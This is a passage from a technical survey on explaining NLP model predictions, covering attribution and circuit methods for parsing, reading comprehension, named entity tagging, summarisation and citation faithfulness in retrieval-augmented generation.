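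But a parser can often make the right choice without that noun. Collins and Brooks, in *Prepositional Phrase Attachment through a Backed-Off Model* (1995), studied the same ambiguity in newspaper text. Always attaching the phrase to the noun before it was right 59.0% of the time, and choosing the usual attachment for each preposition was right 72.2% of the time. "Of", for instance, nearly always attaches to a noun. They also measured how well their program did when it had to rely on particular pairs of words:

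| Words used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Preposition and first noun ("with", "cat") | 82.1% |
| Preposition and verb ("with", "saw") | 80.1% |
| Preposition and disambiguating noun ("with", "telescope") | 75.9% |

The program used each pair on a somewhat different set of sentences, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the verb and the first noun seem at least as useful as the disambiguating noun. Collins and Brooks describe an earlier system that did not use that noun and was right 80% of the time on other news text.

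An explanation that ranks "telescope" low could therefore be a faithful account of a parser that relied on "saw" and "with". A person would use the noun to settle the question, so ranking it highly is evidence of plausibility. A high ranking would be better evidence of faithfulness if researchers kept only the sentences in which changing the noun changes the parser's choice, because there the parser demonstrably uses the noun.

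### Whole trees

Little research explains whole trees. Yin and colleagues chose prepositional phrases to avoid interpreting the structured output as a whole. Falenska and Kuhn explained links one at a time and averaged the results, and Gaddy and colleagues studied what a parser had learned in general. None of these studies attributed a complete tree to the words of its sentence.

A parse is hard to explain partly because of the number of scores. A twenty-word sentence has twenty links, so scoring every word for every link takes 400 numbers. Adding them up for each word can hide opposite effects, as it does with generated text. A contrast with the second-best tree is more manageable when the two trees differ in only a few links. Users often want an explanation because the parser has made a mistake and they know the correct tree, and a contrast would also suit this case.

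### Syntax inside a language model

A much larger body of research looks for syntax inside language models that were not trained to parse. It tests whether the model has learned about grammatical structure, and there may be no parse to explain. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on the subject. Many use probing, training a small classifier to predict grammatical information from the model's internal vectors, as Gaddy and colleagues did with their parser. Of 147 studies that used probing, 85% recovered such information.

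Recovering information from a model does not show that the model uses it. To test this, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes, but 81% of the work that Graichen and colleagues reviewed was purely observational. They conclude that understanding of the mechanisms is still limited.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) is one of the studies that do intervene. It examines how the language model pythia-1b chooses "are" rather than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Most of the effect on this choice comes from 18 neurons and one attention head. The head carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. When Yao and colleagues replaced the activity of these parts with its average, the model's preference for the correct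 verb, measured as a difference in log-probability, fell by 78%. When they swapped in the activity from a matching sentence with "key" instead of "keys", or the reverse, the preference moved 83% of the way to the other verb form.

This is stronger causal evidence than anything available for parsers, but it concerns a single grammatical rule. The circuit signals whether the subject is singular or plural but does not produce a head for every word. Yao and colleagues selected some of the neurons by hand and don't present the circuit as the complete mechanism.

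A language model can also write out a parse as text. Gaddy and colleagues mention a 2015 neural parser that wrote trees token by token, and 98.5% of its outputs were valid although nothing forced them to be. Explaining such a parse means explaining generated text, where each token has its own prefix and target score. A circuit that helps the model choose between "is" and "are" may play no part in producing the parse.

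## How is an answer span explained?

A reading-comprehension model such as BERT computes separate probabilities for where the answer starts and where it ends, so a user can explain the start, the end or both together.

### Explaining the start, the end or both

Take the question "When did the bridge open?" and the passage "The bridge opened in June 1932 and closed in May 1940". Suppose the model computes these probabilities:

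| | June | 1932 | May | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| End | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The most likely start is "May" and the most likely end is "1932", but this end comes before the start, so decoding has to compare the legal spans. BERT ranks spans by the sum of their start and end scores, which gives the same order as multiplying the two probabilities. "June 1932" gets 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, and "May 1940" gets 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15. No other legal span scores higher than "June 1932", so the model gives that as its answer.

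An attribution for the start alone can't explain why the answer begins with "June", because "May" had the higher start probability. A contrast between the two answers can:

$$\log\frac{0.24}{0.15} = \underbrace{\log\frac{0.40}{0.50}}_{\text{start}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{0.60}{0.30}}_{\text{end}} = -0.22 + 0.69 = 0.47$$

The start probabilities favoured "May 1940", but the end probabilities favoured "June 1932" by a larger margin. These margins only matter when the best start and the best end conflict. Otherwise, the model returns the best start and the best end, and each has its own explanation.

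Those two explanations may still disagree. Here is what occlusion might show for three words, with log-probabilities as the target scores:

| Word replaced | Start at "June" | End at "1932" | Score for start | Score for end | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.60 | | | |
| opened | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.69 | +0.69 | +1.39 |
| in (before "June") | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.69 | 0.00 | +0.69 |
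| and | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.22 | +0.22 | 0.00 |

The joint target is the sum of the start and end log-probabilities, so its attributions are the sums of the separate ones. It suits explaining why the model chose an answer, but it hides the effects of "and" on the start and end, which cancel out. Separate attributions are better for explaining boundary errors. If the model had answered "1932" instead of "June 1932", the end would be right and only the start would need explaining.

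The joint score also treats the start and end as independent. In the example, it gives its highest probability, 0.30, to the impossible span that starts at "May" and ends at "1932". Dividing by the total probability of all legal spans would fix this, but the score would then no longer split neatly into a start part and an end part.

### Early results on BERT

Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, explained the joint probability of an answer's start and end. To find out what each of BERT's 12 layers contributes, they applied integrated gradients one layer at a time, treating everything below that layer as a black box that supplies one vector per word. They used all-zero vectors as the baseline and measured each word's importance by the length of its attribution vector.

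Ramnath and colleagues sorted the five most important passage words at each layer into categories. On SQuAD, a data set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the share of words from the answer rose from 27% at the first layer to 35% at the last, while the share that also appeared in the question fell from 23% to 12%. They conclude that BERT first connects the question with the passage and later concentrates on the answer and its surroundings. BERT's design explains part of this trend, because the model computes the start and end scores directly from the final vectors of the candidate words.

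The result for "how many" and "how much" questions was more puzzling. Ramnath and colleagues measured the share of a passage's numbers that were among the five most important words. On SQuAD, this share rose from 5.6% at the first layer to 15.5% at the last. In one example, the answer was "eight", but the later layers also gave high importance to "four" and "second". Yet BERT answered 87% of these questions exactly right.

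Competition between candidates may explain this. Raising the score of "four" lowers the probability of "eight", so "four" could have a large negative attribution, but a vector's length does not show the sign.

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) computes separate attributions for the start and the end of the answer. Integrated gradients has a weakness on text because most points on the straight line between the baseline and a word's embedding are not close to any real word. The paper's method, UDIG, addresses this by placing evenly spaced points on the line and replacing each with a nearby word's embedding, adjusted so that every component moves steadily from the baseline to the input. An earlier method, Discretized Integrated Gradients (DIG), also steps through real words, but its steps can be uneven and stray far from the line.

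They compared the methods on 950 SQuAD questions, masking the top half of the tokens for comprehensiveness.

| Method | Start: comprehensiveness | Start: sufficiency | End: comprehensiveness | End: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.732 | 0.472 | 0.738 | 0.491 |
| DIG | 0.724 | 0.523 | 0.735 | 0.531 |
| UDIG | 0.742 | 0.446 | 0.751 | 0.468 |

UDIG did best throughout, but its lead in comprehensiveness was small, and it takes more computation than the other two. Masking half of the tokens is a crude test because it will often remove the answer. Sinha Roy and Kundu also did not include random scores for comparison. The start and end results are similar on average, but the two attributions may still have highlighted different words for a given question.

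### Several names in one sentence

*AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that explains a prediction by treating the model's own output as the correct label and computing the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A reading-comprehension model returns one answer span, so the toolkit creates a single labelled example and gives the user one attribution for the whole span. A named entity tagger may return several entities from the same sentence, so the toolkit creates one example per entity and explains each separately.

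AllenNLP's documentation page on its *sentence tagger* illustrates this with "Mary went to Seattle to visit Microsoft Research". The tagger finds a person, a place and an organisation, so the toolkit makes three copies of the sentence, one for each entity. In each copy, it keeps that entity's tags and labels every other word "O", for "outside any name".

On its own, this relabelling would distort the explanation. In the copy for "Seattle", the label for "Mary" is now "O", although the tagger labels her a person with near certainty. Suppose it gives "Seattle" a 0.95 probability of being a place and "Mary" a 0.01 probability of being "O". The loss is −log 0.95 = 0.05 for "Seattle" and −log 0.01 = 4.6 for "Mary", so the gradient would come mostly from "Mary", the wrong name. The toolkit therefore sets a flag that excludes all words labelled "O" from the loss, which leaves only "Seattle".

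The remaining tags still mark the entity's boundaries. "Microsoft" is tagged as the first word of an organisation and "Research" as the last, so the explanation covers where the name begins and ends as well as its type. EXSEQREG compares only the possible types for a given region, so it can't explain the boundaries.

The toolkit also offers input reduction, which repeatedly removes the word with the smallest gradient while the prediction stays the same. In one sentence with three entities, the words "in downtown" were enough for the tagger to predict the location. Wallace and colleagues present this as a rule the model had learned. They also note that the reduced inputs are usually nonsensical, so the result may not describe how the tagger treats ordinary sentences.

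Some models find names by span prediction instead of tagging. *SPANNER* (Fu, Huang and Liu, 2021) describes a model that lists every possible span and assigns each one a label. "London is beautiful" has six spans, and only "London" is labelled a location. Each name gets a single probability, which is a convenient target score. But when two predicted names overlap, decoding keeps only the more probable one. If the model drops "Microsoft" because "Microsoft Research" scored higher, an explanation has to include the score of the longer name.

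### Scores for pairs of words

All the attributions so far give one score to each word. In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) argue that this format is poorly suited to reading comprehension, because the task is to match a question with a passage. A high score for "1932" does not show whether the model connected it to "open" or merely to "When", so they also tested methods that score pairs of words.

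Their test starts from how people read an explanation. Someone who sees a highlighted word will expect the answer to change if the word changes. Ye and colleagues turned this expectation into a procedure:

1. State a hypothesis about the model, for example that it compares two properties named in the passage.
2. Write realistic counterfactuals, changed versions of the passage that could occur in practice, and run the model on them to see whether the hypothesis is true.
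3. Predict the result of step 2 from the explanation of the original example alone.

In one example from Ye and colleagues, the question was whether two films are both documentaries, and the model correctly answered "yes". Integrated gradients gave high scores to the word "documentary" in both films' descriptions, as did DiffMask, a method that learns which words can be masked without changing the answer. These scores suggest that the model compared the two descriptions. But when Ye and colleagues replaced one or both of these words with "romance", the model still answered "yes" every time. Their pairwise method had put most of the weight on links with words in the question and little on "documentary". This explanation looked less plausible but reflected the model's behaviour more accurately.

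That method builds on attention attribution, which applies integrated gradients to attention weights instead of word embeddings. The original version raises the attention weights in all layers from zero to their real values at the same time. In a real network, the weights in higher layers depend on what happens in lower ones, so Ye and colleagues suspected that forcing them all at once distorts the gradients. Their version changes one layer *l* at a time and lets the network compute the others as usual:

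$$\mathrm{ATTR}(A_l) = A_l \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_l(\alpha A_l)}{\partial A_l}\, d\alpha$$

Here $A_l$ contains the layer's attention weights, and $F_l(\alpha A_l)$ is the model's output when that layer's weights are multiplied by $\alpha$. Adding the results over all heads and layers gives a score $s_{ij}$ for each pair of words. By completeness, the scores for one layer add up to the effect of switching off that layer's attention, but the total over all layers has no such simple meaning.

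To turn an explanation into a prediction, Ye and colleagues added up the scores of the relevant words, such as the two occurrences of "documentary". If the total was above a threshold, they predicted that changing those words would change the answer. For pairwise methods, they added up the scores of every pair that included one of the words.

They used three kinds of questions. The first were yes-or-no comparisons from HotpotQA, a data set whose questions require combining facts. The second were HotpotQA's "bridge" questions, which identify something indirectly, as in "What government position was held by the woman who…". For these, each counterfactual added a misleading sentence that answered only the main part of the question, such as one about another woman in government. They hypothesised that the model would not be fooled. The third came from an adversarial version of SQuAD with misleading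 sentences in the passages. Simulation accuracy is the percentage of cases in which the prediction matched the model's behaviour.

| Basis for the prediction | Scores | Yes-or-no | Bridge | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common outcome | – | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Model's confidence | – | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| LIME | words | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | words | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
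| Integrated gradients | words | 72.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| DiffMask | words | 66.0 | 68.0 | 57.6 |
| Archipelago | pairs | 56.0 | 62.0 | 58.6 |
| Attention attribution | pairs | 66.0 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | pairs | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

The layer-wise method did best on all three, but its lead was large only on the yes-or-no questions. Each HotpotQA test had just 50 base examples, so 84% against 72% means 42 correct predictions against 36. Ye and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximise accuracy on these same examples, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

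The results give limited support to the argument about format. Archipelago also scores combinations of words, by masking everything else, and it did worse than LIME on all three tests. Adding up the scores of every pair that includes "documentary" gives one total for that word, so the prediction did not depend on which question words it was paired with. The advantage may therefore come from measuring attention links layer by layer rather than from presenting the result as pairs.

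Ye and colleagues also found that changing the order of the paragraphs often changed the answer, probably because the model had learned that answers tend to come early. None of the methods could reveal this sensitivity to order.

### Interactions in longer texts

Better evidence that combinations matter comes from Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*. Their method fits a surrogate model to the effects of masking, as LIME and ContextCite do, but the surrogate includes interactions. Recall the document in which support for the answer was 1 if either of two sentences was present, a pattern that a linear surrogate fits poorly. With $m_i = 1$ if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it is masked, SPEX can represent it exactly:

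$$f(m) = \tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}(-1)^{m_1} - \tfrac{1}{4}(-1)^{m_2} - \tfrac{1}{4}(-1)^{m_1+m_2}$$

The last term is the interaction. A text with 100 sentences has 4,950 possible pairs and many more groups of three or more, so testing them all is impractical. SPEX assumes that only a few interactions are strong. To find them, it uses an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications, to choose which sentences to mask, and then decodes the model's responses.

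Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on HotpotQA with a small Llama model, rescoring its original answer each time they masked sentences. On long inputs from this and two other data sets, SPEX predicted the effects of random masking up to 20% better than methods that score units individually. The interactions it found on HotpotQA also tended to match the sentences that annotators had marked as necessary. SPEX needs many model runs, around 20,000 for 100 sentences with Kang and colleagues' settings. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) reports a successor that needs a tenth as many. It relies on the observation that when several features interact strongly, smaller groups of the same features usually interact too.

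### Circuits for answering from a text

A language model answers a question by writing, so it has no start or end probabilities even if it copies the answer word for word. It can also answer from memory instead of the text. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the model responsible for answering from the text and those responsible for answering from memory, and called each set of parts a circuit.

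They began with 1,000 factual questions, each with a short text. To make the model answer from the text, they replaced the true answer in it with a similar false one. If the text puts the Space Needle in New York, a model that answers "New York" must have used the text. To make the model answer from memory, they replaced the answer in the text with a dash, so a model that answers "Seattle" must have remembered it.

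Next, they ran the model on each question and on a corrupted version about something unrelated, such as Big Sur in California. They copied one component's output from the corrupted run into the original run, held all the other components at their original values, and measured how far the answer's probability fell. This isolates the component's direct effect on the output. Finally, they ranked the components by this effect and added them to a set in that order until replacing the whole set nearly eliminated the answer.

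About 10 attention heads were enough for answers from the text, while answers from memory required more than 30. Answers from memory also depended more on the MLPs, the blocks that process each token's vector separately. Basu and colleagues say the two circuits overlap little, although in Llama-3-8B, six of the 14 heads they list for the text are also on the much longer list for memory.

Three interventions support the distinction. On a different data set with altered answers, removing the text circuit lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 84% to 12%. For questions that the model was answering from memory, Basu and colleagues strengthened the text circuit's attention to the altered answer in the text, and the model then gave that answer in 92% of cases. Switching off the main MLPs in the memory circuit had the same effect in 68% of cases.

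### From an attention head to a source

Some heads in the text circuit attend almost entirely to the place where the answer appears. Basu and colleagues used one such head per model as an attribution method, AttnAttrib. For each word of the answer, it finds the sentence the head attends to most, and returns the highest-scoring sentences. This requires no extra runs because the model computes the attention weights anyway.

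AttnAttrib located the annotated source better than gradients, sentence similarity or asking the model to quote its source. On simple HotpotQA questions, its F1 score (F-measure) was about 20% higher than that of the other methods. On questions that require several facts, its F1 with Llama-3-8B ranged from 0.59 for one reasoning step to 0.43 for five. On comparison questions like the one about the documentaries, its F1 was only 0.14 when the model answered just "yes" or "no", because a head that finds words to copy is of little use when the answer contains none. It was 0.48 when the model also wrote out its evidence.

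Finding the right sentence does not prove that the model used it. Basu and colleagues found that the head still attended strongly to the answer's position in the text when the model was answering from memory. They used this to raise accuracy by up to 9%, by adding the highlighted text to the prompt. But the same behaviour means that AttnAttrib can attribute an answer to the text when it came from the model's memory.

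Attention weights have a further limitation, which Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, address. Suppose a text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question is who has been to Paris. A useful head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and add information that favours "Yuki". To find such heads, they measure what each head contributes to the answer's logit from each token *j*:

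$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\, u_y^{\top} W_O\, v_j$$

The attention weight is $\alpha_j$, and $W_O v_j$ is the vector that the head would pass on from token *j*. Multiplying by $u_y$ gives its effect on the logit of the answer token *y*. In the illustration, one head has an attention weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while another has a weight of 0.08 and adds 1.3.

Gema and colleagues ranked heads by how much more each contributed from the relevant passage than from the rest of the text. Disabling the top 50 in Qwen3-8B reduced its score on such questions from 0.401 to zero, while disabling the top 50 from an earlier attention-based method reduced it to 0.292. Recall of memorised facts and simple arithmetic were unaffected. In the largest Gemma 3 model they tested, however, disabling heads chosen by a similar ranking that used only attention did more damage. The method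 identifies which heads matter, but they did not test whether those heads point users to the right source.

*MultAttnAttrib* (2026) extends AttnAttrib to documents with images and combines several attention heads, selected using 90 labelled examples. On questions about the text alone, it had an F1 of 0.596 and was about seven times faster than prompting the same Qwen model to name its sources, which scored 0.485. Prompting GPT-5.4 also scored 0.596. When a search step narrowed the document to a few passages and captions replaced the images, GPT-5.4 reached 0.888, while the best result for *MultAttnAttrib* with a search step was 0.665. A user who only wants to check an answer may therefore do better asking a strong model for the source. However, GPT-5.4 was finding evidence for an answer it had been given, so its citations do not show how the answer was produced.

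## How is a summary explained?

An extractive summariser copies sentences from a document, while an abstractive one writes its own. Explaining an extractive summary means explaining why the model chose those sentences. An abstractive summary is generated text, like a translation, but it leaves out most of its source, and some of its words may come from what the model learned in training.

### Why is this sentence in the summary?

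BERTSum, Liu and Lapata's extractive summariser, places a marker before each sentence and uses the marker's vector to represent that sentence. Two further Transformer layers combine information across these vectors before the sigmoid turns each one into a score, so a sentence's score depends partly on the rest of the document.

Decoding then takes the three best-scoring sentences, skipping any that shares three consecutive words with one already chosen. Here is an invented example:

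| Sentence | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.91 | chosen |
| Second | 0.88 | skipped, because it repeats "the city council" from the first |
| Third | 0.74 | chosen |
| Fourth | 0.70 | chosen |
| Fifth | 0.66 | not reached |

An attribution for the fourth sentence's score might highlight "mayor" and "budget". That could faithfully explain why the sentence scored 0.70, but the score alone did not put it in the summary. If the second sentence had said "councillors" instead of "the city council", and the scores had stayed the same, the summary would have consisted of the first three sentences, and the fourth would have been left out despite having the same score and attribution.

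An adequate explanation would add the competitors, the cut-off and the skipping rule: three sentences scored higher, the summary has room for three, and the second sentence lost its place because of a particular phrase. It would also give the margin over the fifth sentence, which is only 0.04 (0.70 against 0.66). A contrastive attribution for that difference could then show why the fourth sentence beat the fifth. The skipping rule measurably affects the summaries. *Fine-tune BERT for Extractive Summarization* (Liu, 2019) tested an early version of BERTSum on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Without the rule, its ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, fell from 43.23 to 42.57. Adding the extra Transformer layers to a simpler version of the network changed the score by only 0.02.

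Some other summarisers make the selection easier to explain. Nallapati, Zhou and Ma (2016), in *Classify or Select*, built neural models whose decisions split into parts for a sentence's information content, salience and redundancy, so a user can see when repetition counted against a sentence. *Investigating Entropy for Extractive Document Summarization* (2021) describes E-Summ, a non-neural method whose steps a user can retrace. In one example, it picked candidate sentences topic by topic, chose the three with the highest total score within 100 words, and added a fourth because there was still room. An attribution for BERTSum would leave out this last reason, which is about the cut-off.

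Attributions to words also miss the effect of a sentence's position. News articles usually put the most important facts first, and summarisers learn this. Liu and Lapata found that a Transformer without pre-training took most of its sentences from the start of the article, while BERTSum's were more spread out. BERTSum still receives each sentence's position as a separate input, which word scores do not cover. Liu, Shi and Chen (2020), in *Conditional Neural Generation using Sub-Aspect Functions for Extractive News Summarization*, trained a summariser with separate switches for importance, diversity and position. With position switched off, its summaries were about as good as those of standard models, so a user could compare the two settings to see which sentences were selected because of their position.

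### Attention patterns in BERTSum

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation*, examined how BERTSum scores sentences. They used gradients to estimate how much each attention head mattered, then inspected the top three heads in each layer on five articles, which took less than an hour. To check that a pattern was not a coincidence, they measured its relevance to each head *h* over the whole validation set *X*:

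$$\mathrm{GR}(P, h) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}^{(x,h)}\, \mathbb{1}[P(x_i, x_j)]$$

This is the average share of the head's attention that goes to pairs of tokens fitting the pattern *P*. They kept a pattern if at least one head scored more than three standard deviations above the mean. Three patterns passed:

- Matching tokens: a word attends to other occurrences of the same word.
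- Within the sentence: a word attends to words in its own sentence.
- Position: a word attends to the word just before or just after it.

Li and colleagues then trained small summarisers with these patterns built into their attention heads. The matching-token pattern alone raised ROUGE-1 by 0.03 points and the within-sentence pattern alone raised it by 0.05, but the two together raised it by 0.84. Li and colleagues suggest that the combination lets the model favour sentences containing words that occur often in the document. Adding heads with the patterns to BERTSum raised ROUGE-1 by 0.25, from 42.33 to 42.58, while adding the same number of ordinary heads raised it by 0.01.

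These gains show that the patterns are useful for summarising. They are weaker evidence about what the original BERTSum relied on, and some of its important heads showed no pattern that people could interpret. The same three patterns also appeared in a model that divides texts into topics, so they are not specific to summarisation. The study does not address selection, and its main experiments ran without the rule that skips repeated phrases.

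Very little research explains the selection as a whole. Li and colleagues call it an open question why and how extractive models work so well. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (Xu and Durrett, 2021) lists interpreting extractive models as future work. The obvious experiment would be to change the competing sentences, the length limit and the skipping rule one at a time and record which sentences enter or leave the summary. This would need no new theory, since the selection procedure is fully known.

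### When does a summariser use the document?

Xu and Durrett study abstractive summarisers. They first ask whether the model needed the document at all to produce a word, and then which part of the document led to that word. They compare four configurations of BART, a pre-trained language model, all of which read the summary's prefix.

| Configuration | Model | Document |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{LM}_\varnothing$ | BART before it learned to summarise | none |
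| $S_\varnothing$ | BART fine-tuned on summaries | none |
| $S_{\text{part}}$ | BART fine-tuned on summaries | part |
| $S_{\text{full}}$ | BART fine-tuned on summaries | all |

At each step, every configuration gives a probability to each token in the vocabulary. The distance between two such distributions *P* and *Q* is

$$D(P, Q) = \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if no token has a positive probability in both. Xu and Durrett chose it because the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence was unstable with such a large vocabulary.

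One summary began "David Cameron has urged Londoners to vote for the Conservatives" and later mentioned "Labour's Sadiq Khan". After "David", the fine-tuned model gave "Cameron" a probability of 0.99 with the article and 0.01 without it, so the distance between the two predictions is nearly 2. After "Sadiq", it gave "Khan" a probability of 0.99 with or without the article.

Xu and Durrett placed every generated token on a map, with its distance from $\mathrm{LM}_\varnothing$ to $S_{\text{full}}$ on one axis and from $S_\varnothing$ to $S_{\text{full}}$ on the other. These are the shares for XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries:

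| Region | $\mathrm{LM}_\varnothing$ to $S_{\text{full}}$ | $S_\varnothing$ to $S_{\text{full}}$ | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the document | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 69.6% |
| Like a plain language model | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 17.6% |
| Only the pre-trained model agrees | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 2 | 2.5% |
| Only the fine-tuned model agrees | 1.5 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 2.1% |
| Gaps between the regions | | | about 8% |

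They drew the boundaries by eye, but most tokens fall in the corners or along the edges of the map, so moving the boundaries slightly would change little. Prepositions and words such as "the" make up about half of the tokens in the second region. Other tokens in that region complete a familiar name, as "Nations" does after "United".

Like rescoring, the map holds the prefix fixed, so it misses the document's indirect influence through earlier words. The model could predict "Khan" without the document once it had written "Sadiq", but it needed the document to write "Sadiq". The figure of 17.6% therefore does not mean that the document had no influence on a sixth of the summary. Xu and Durrett also caution that the full model may arrive at "Khan" differently from the model without the document, even though both predict the same word.

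*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) applies AttriBoT, which removes one piece of the context at a time, to the similar question of whether the model drew on the context or on what it already knew. It sets negative drops in the response's log-probability to zero. The method labels any of the *k* pieces that accounts for at least 1/*k* of the total drop as support from the context. If no piece does, it assumes that the model already had the knowledge. A weakness of this relative threshold is that at least one piece meets it whenever any drop is positive, however small, because shares that add up to 1 cannot all be below 1/*k*. Xu and Durrett's distance is absolute and avoids this problem.

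### Which words of the document mattered?

Xu and Durrett compared four attribution methods on the tokens that did depend on the document. They scored only tokens in the source, siding with those who do not attribute to generated text. They tested each method by showing the model only the article's highest-scoring tokens, or by masking only those tokens. The table gives the average negative log-probability of the word that the full model had written.

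| Method | 1 token shown | 16 shown | 1 token masked | 16 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 3.52 | 2.08 | 1.56 | 3.46 |
| Gradient times input | 3.74 | 2.19 | 1.47 | 3.27 |
| Attention weights | 3.84 | 2.33 | 1.44 | 3.33 |
| Occlusion | 4.28 | 2.23 | 1.30 | 2.98 |
| First tokens of the article | 4.44 | 3.01 | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| Random tokens | 4.43 | 3.52 | 1.06 | 2.89 |

A lower score is better when tokens are shown, and a higher score is better when they are masked. Integrated gradients did best throughout. Occlusion itself works by masking, but it barely beat random choice when 16 tokens were masked, probably because it tests only one token at a time. Tests that showed or removed whole sentences gave similar results.

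Even the best method leaves out a lot. The average was 4.61 with no article and 0.92 with the whole article, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 1% and 40%. Showing the 16 best tokens raised the probability to only about 12%.

Showing the model a word and masking that word can have opposite effects. For "Cameron", occlusion ranked first the word "minister" in "the prime minister". Showing the model "minister" raised the probability of "Cameron" from 0.01 to 0.90, but masking it in the full article changed nothing, so the word was nearly sufficient but not necessary. For the start of "Sadiq", the top-ranked word was "Khan". Showing the model "Khan" had no effect, but masking it lowered the probability from 0.97 to 0.38.

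Sometimes a word in a summary depends on two sentences together. Xu and Durrett looked for cases where the word's probability was below 0.5 with any single sentence, but at least 0.5 higher with a pair than with either sentence alone. In one case, the model wrongly announced the retirement of the Olympic rider Charlotte Dujardin. It had combined a sentence about gold medals won by Dujardin and her horse, Valegro, with one which said that the next Olympics would be the horse's last. Identifying the pair shows where the error came from, which a list of highlighted words might not do. However, most of the apparent combinations they inspected came at the start of a summary, where the model was still choosing what to write about.

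### Phrases memorised in training

The two smallest regions of the map point to memorisation. When given "Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie" without the article, BART gave "Jenner" a probability of 0.99 before fine-tuning and predicted "Minogue" after fine-tuning. Xu and Durrett suspected that the pre-training data contained some of the test articles and their summaries. They searched part of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and found text matching 512 of the 11,490 CNN and Daily Mail test examples, or 4.46%. They could not check BART's own training data, so this supports their suspicion but does not prove it for any particular phrase.

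The other region contains phrases learned during fine-tuning. About 0.5% of the XSum training summaries begin "In our series of letters from African journalists", and the model reproduced this opening. In the XSum training summaries, "from" follows "letters" 49% of the time, compared with 3% in the CNN and Daily Mail training summaries. An explanation based only on the document cannot reveal such a cause.

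These results describe BART models on English news. Few studies examine the internal mechanisms of newer summarisers, and Mishra (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks*, notes that most research on models' internal mechanisms overlooks summarisation. Mishra found that fine-tuning a GPT-like model to summarise made 62% of its attention heads concentrate on fewer tokens, with the largest changes in the middle layers. This finding describes the model in general and cannot explain a particular summary.

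### Text that supports a statement and text that caused it

Most of the recent work on explaining summaries written by large language models looks for the source of each statement. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative sources, which support a statement regardless of which model wrote it, from contributive sources, which caused the model to write it.

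The source text that supports a statement is not always the text that caused the model to write it. The sentence about Valegro's last Olympics helped cause the claim that Dujardin was retiring, but does not support it. If ten articles give the same death toll, all ten support a summary that repeats it, even if the model drew on only one. A reader checking a fact needs support, while a developer investigating an error needs the cause. ContextCite and MExGen look for causes by changing the source and measuring the effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a search for support may find nothing, which is a useful warning about the statement.

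When a model writes its own citations, it may cite a document that supports a statement but that it did not use to produce the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) therefore calls a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and the model relied on that document to produce it.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citations can be shifted to a different passage. A small Qwen model answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence of its answer. They then copied four words from an answer sentence into a passage the model had not cited for it, left the original source in place and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger when it said he played the Joker. After they added "Heath Ledger plays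 the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of statements on one set of questions and 14.8% on another, but only 2.9% on a third. Training that rewarded correct answers did not help. The experiment shows that a few matching words can determine a citation, but not which passage the answer came from. Because it tested question answering, the rate for summaries may differ.

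### LAQuer: finding support for a highlighted phrase

A citation usually covers a whole sentence, although the reader may doubt only one detail. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *LAQuer*, let the user highlight any part of a generated text and then look for the source passages that support it. There are two steps:

1. A language model rewrites the highlighted words as a statement that makes sense on its own. For example, "his views on presidential power" becomes a statement about Brett Kavanaugh's views.
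2. The system searches the sources for passages that support this statement. It either prompts a language model to quote them or compares the model's internal vectors for the source and the output.

Hirsch and colleagues simulated the highlighting by having GPT-4o split summaries into single facts. They then tested automatically whether the selected passages support each fact, both as highlighted and as rewritten. The results are for summaries of several news articles. In "Attribute First", the summariser selects source passages before it writes, so LAQuer only has to search those passages.

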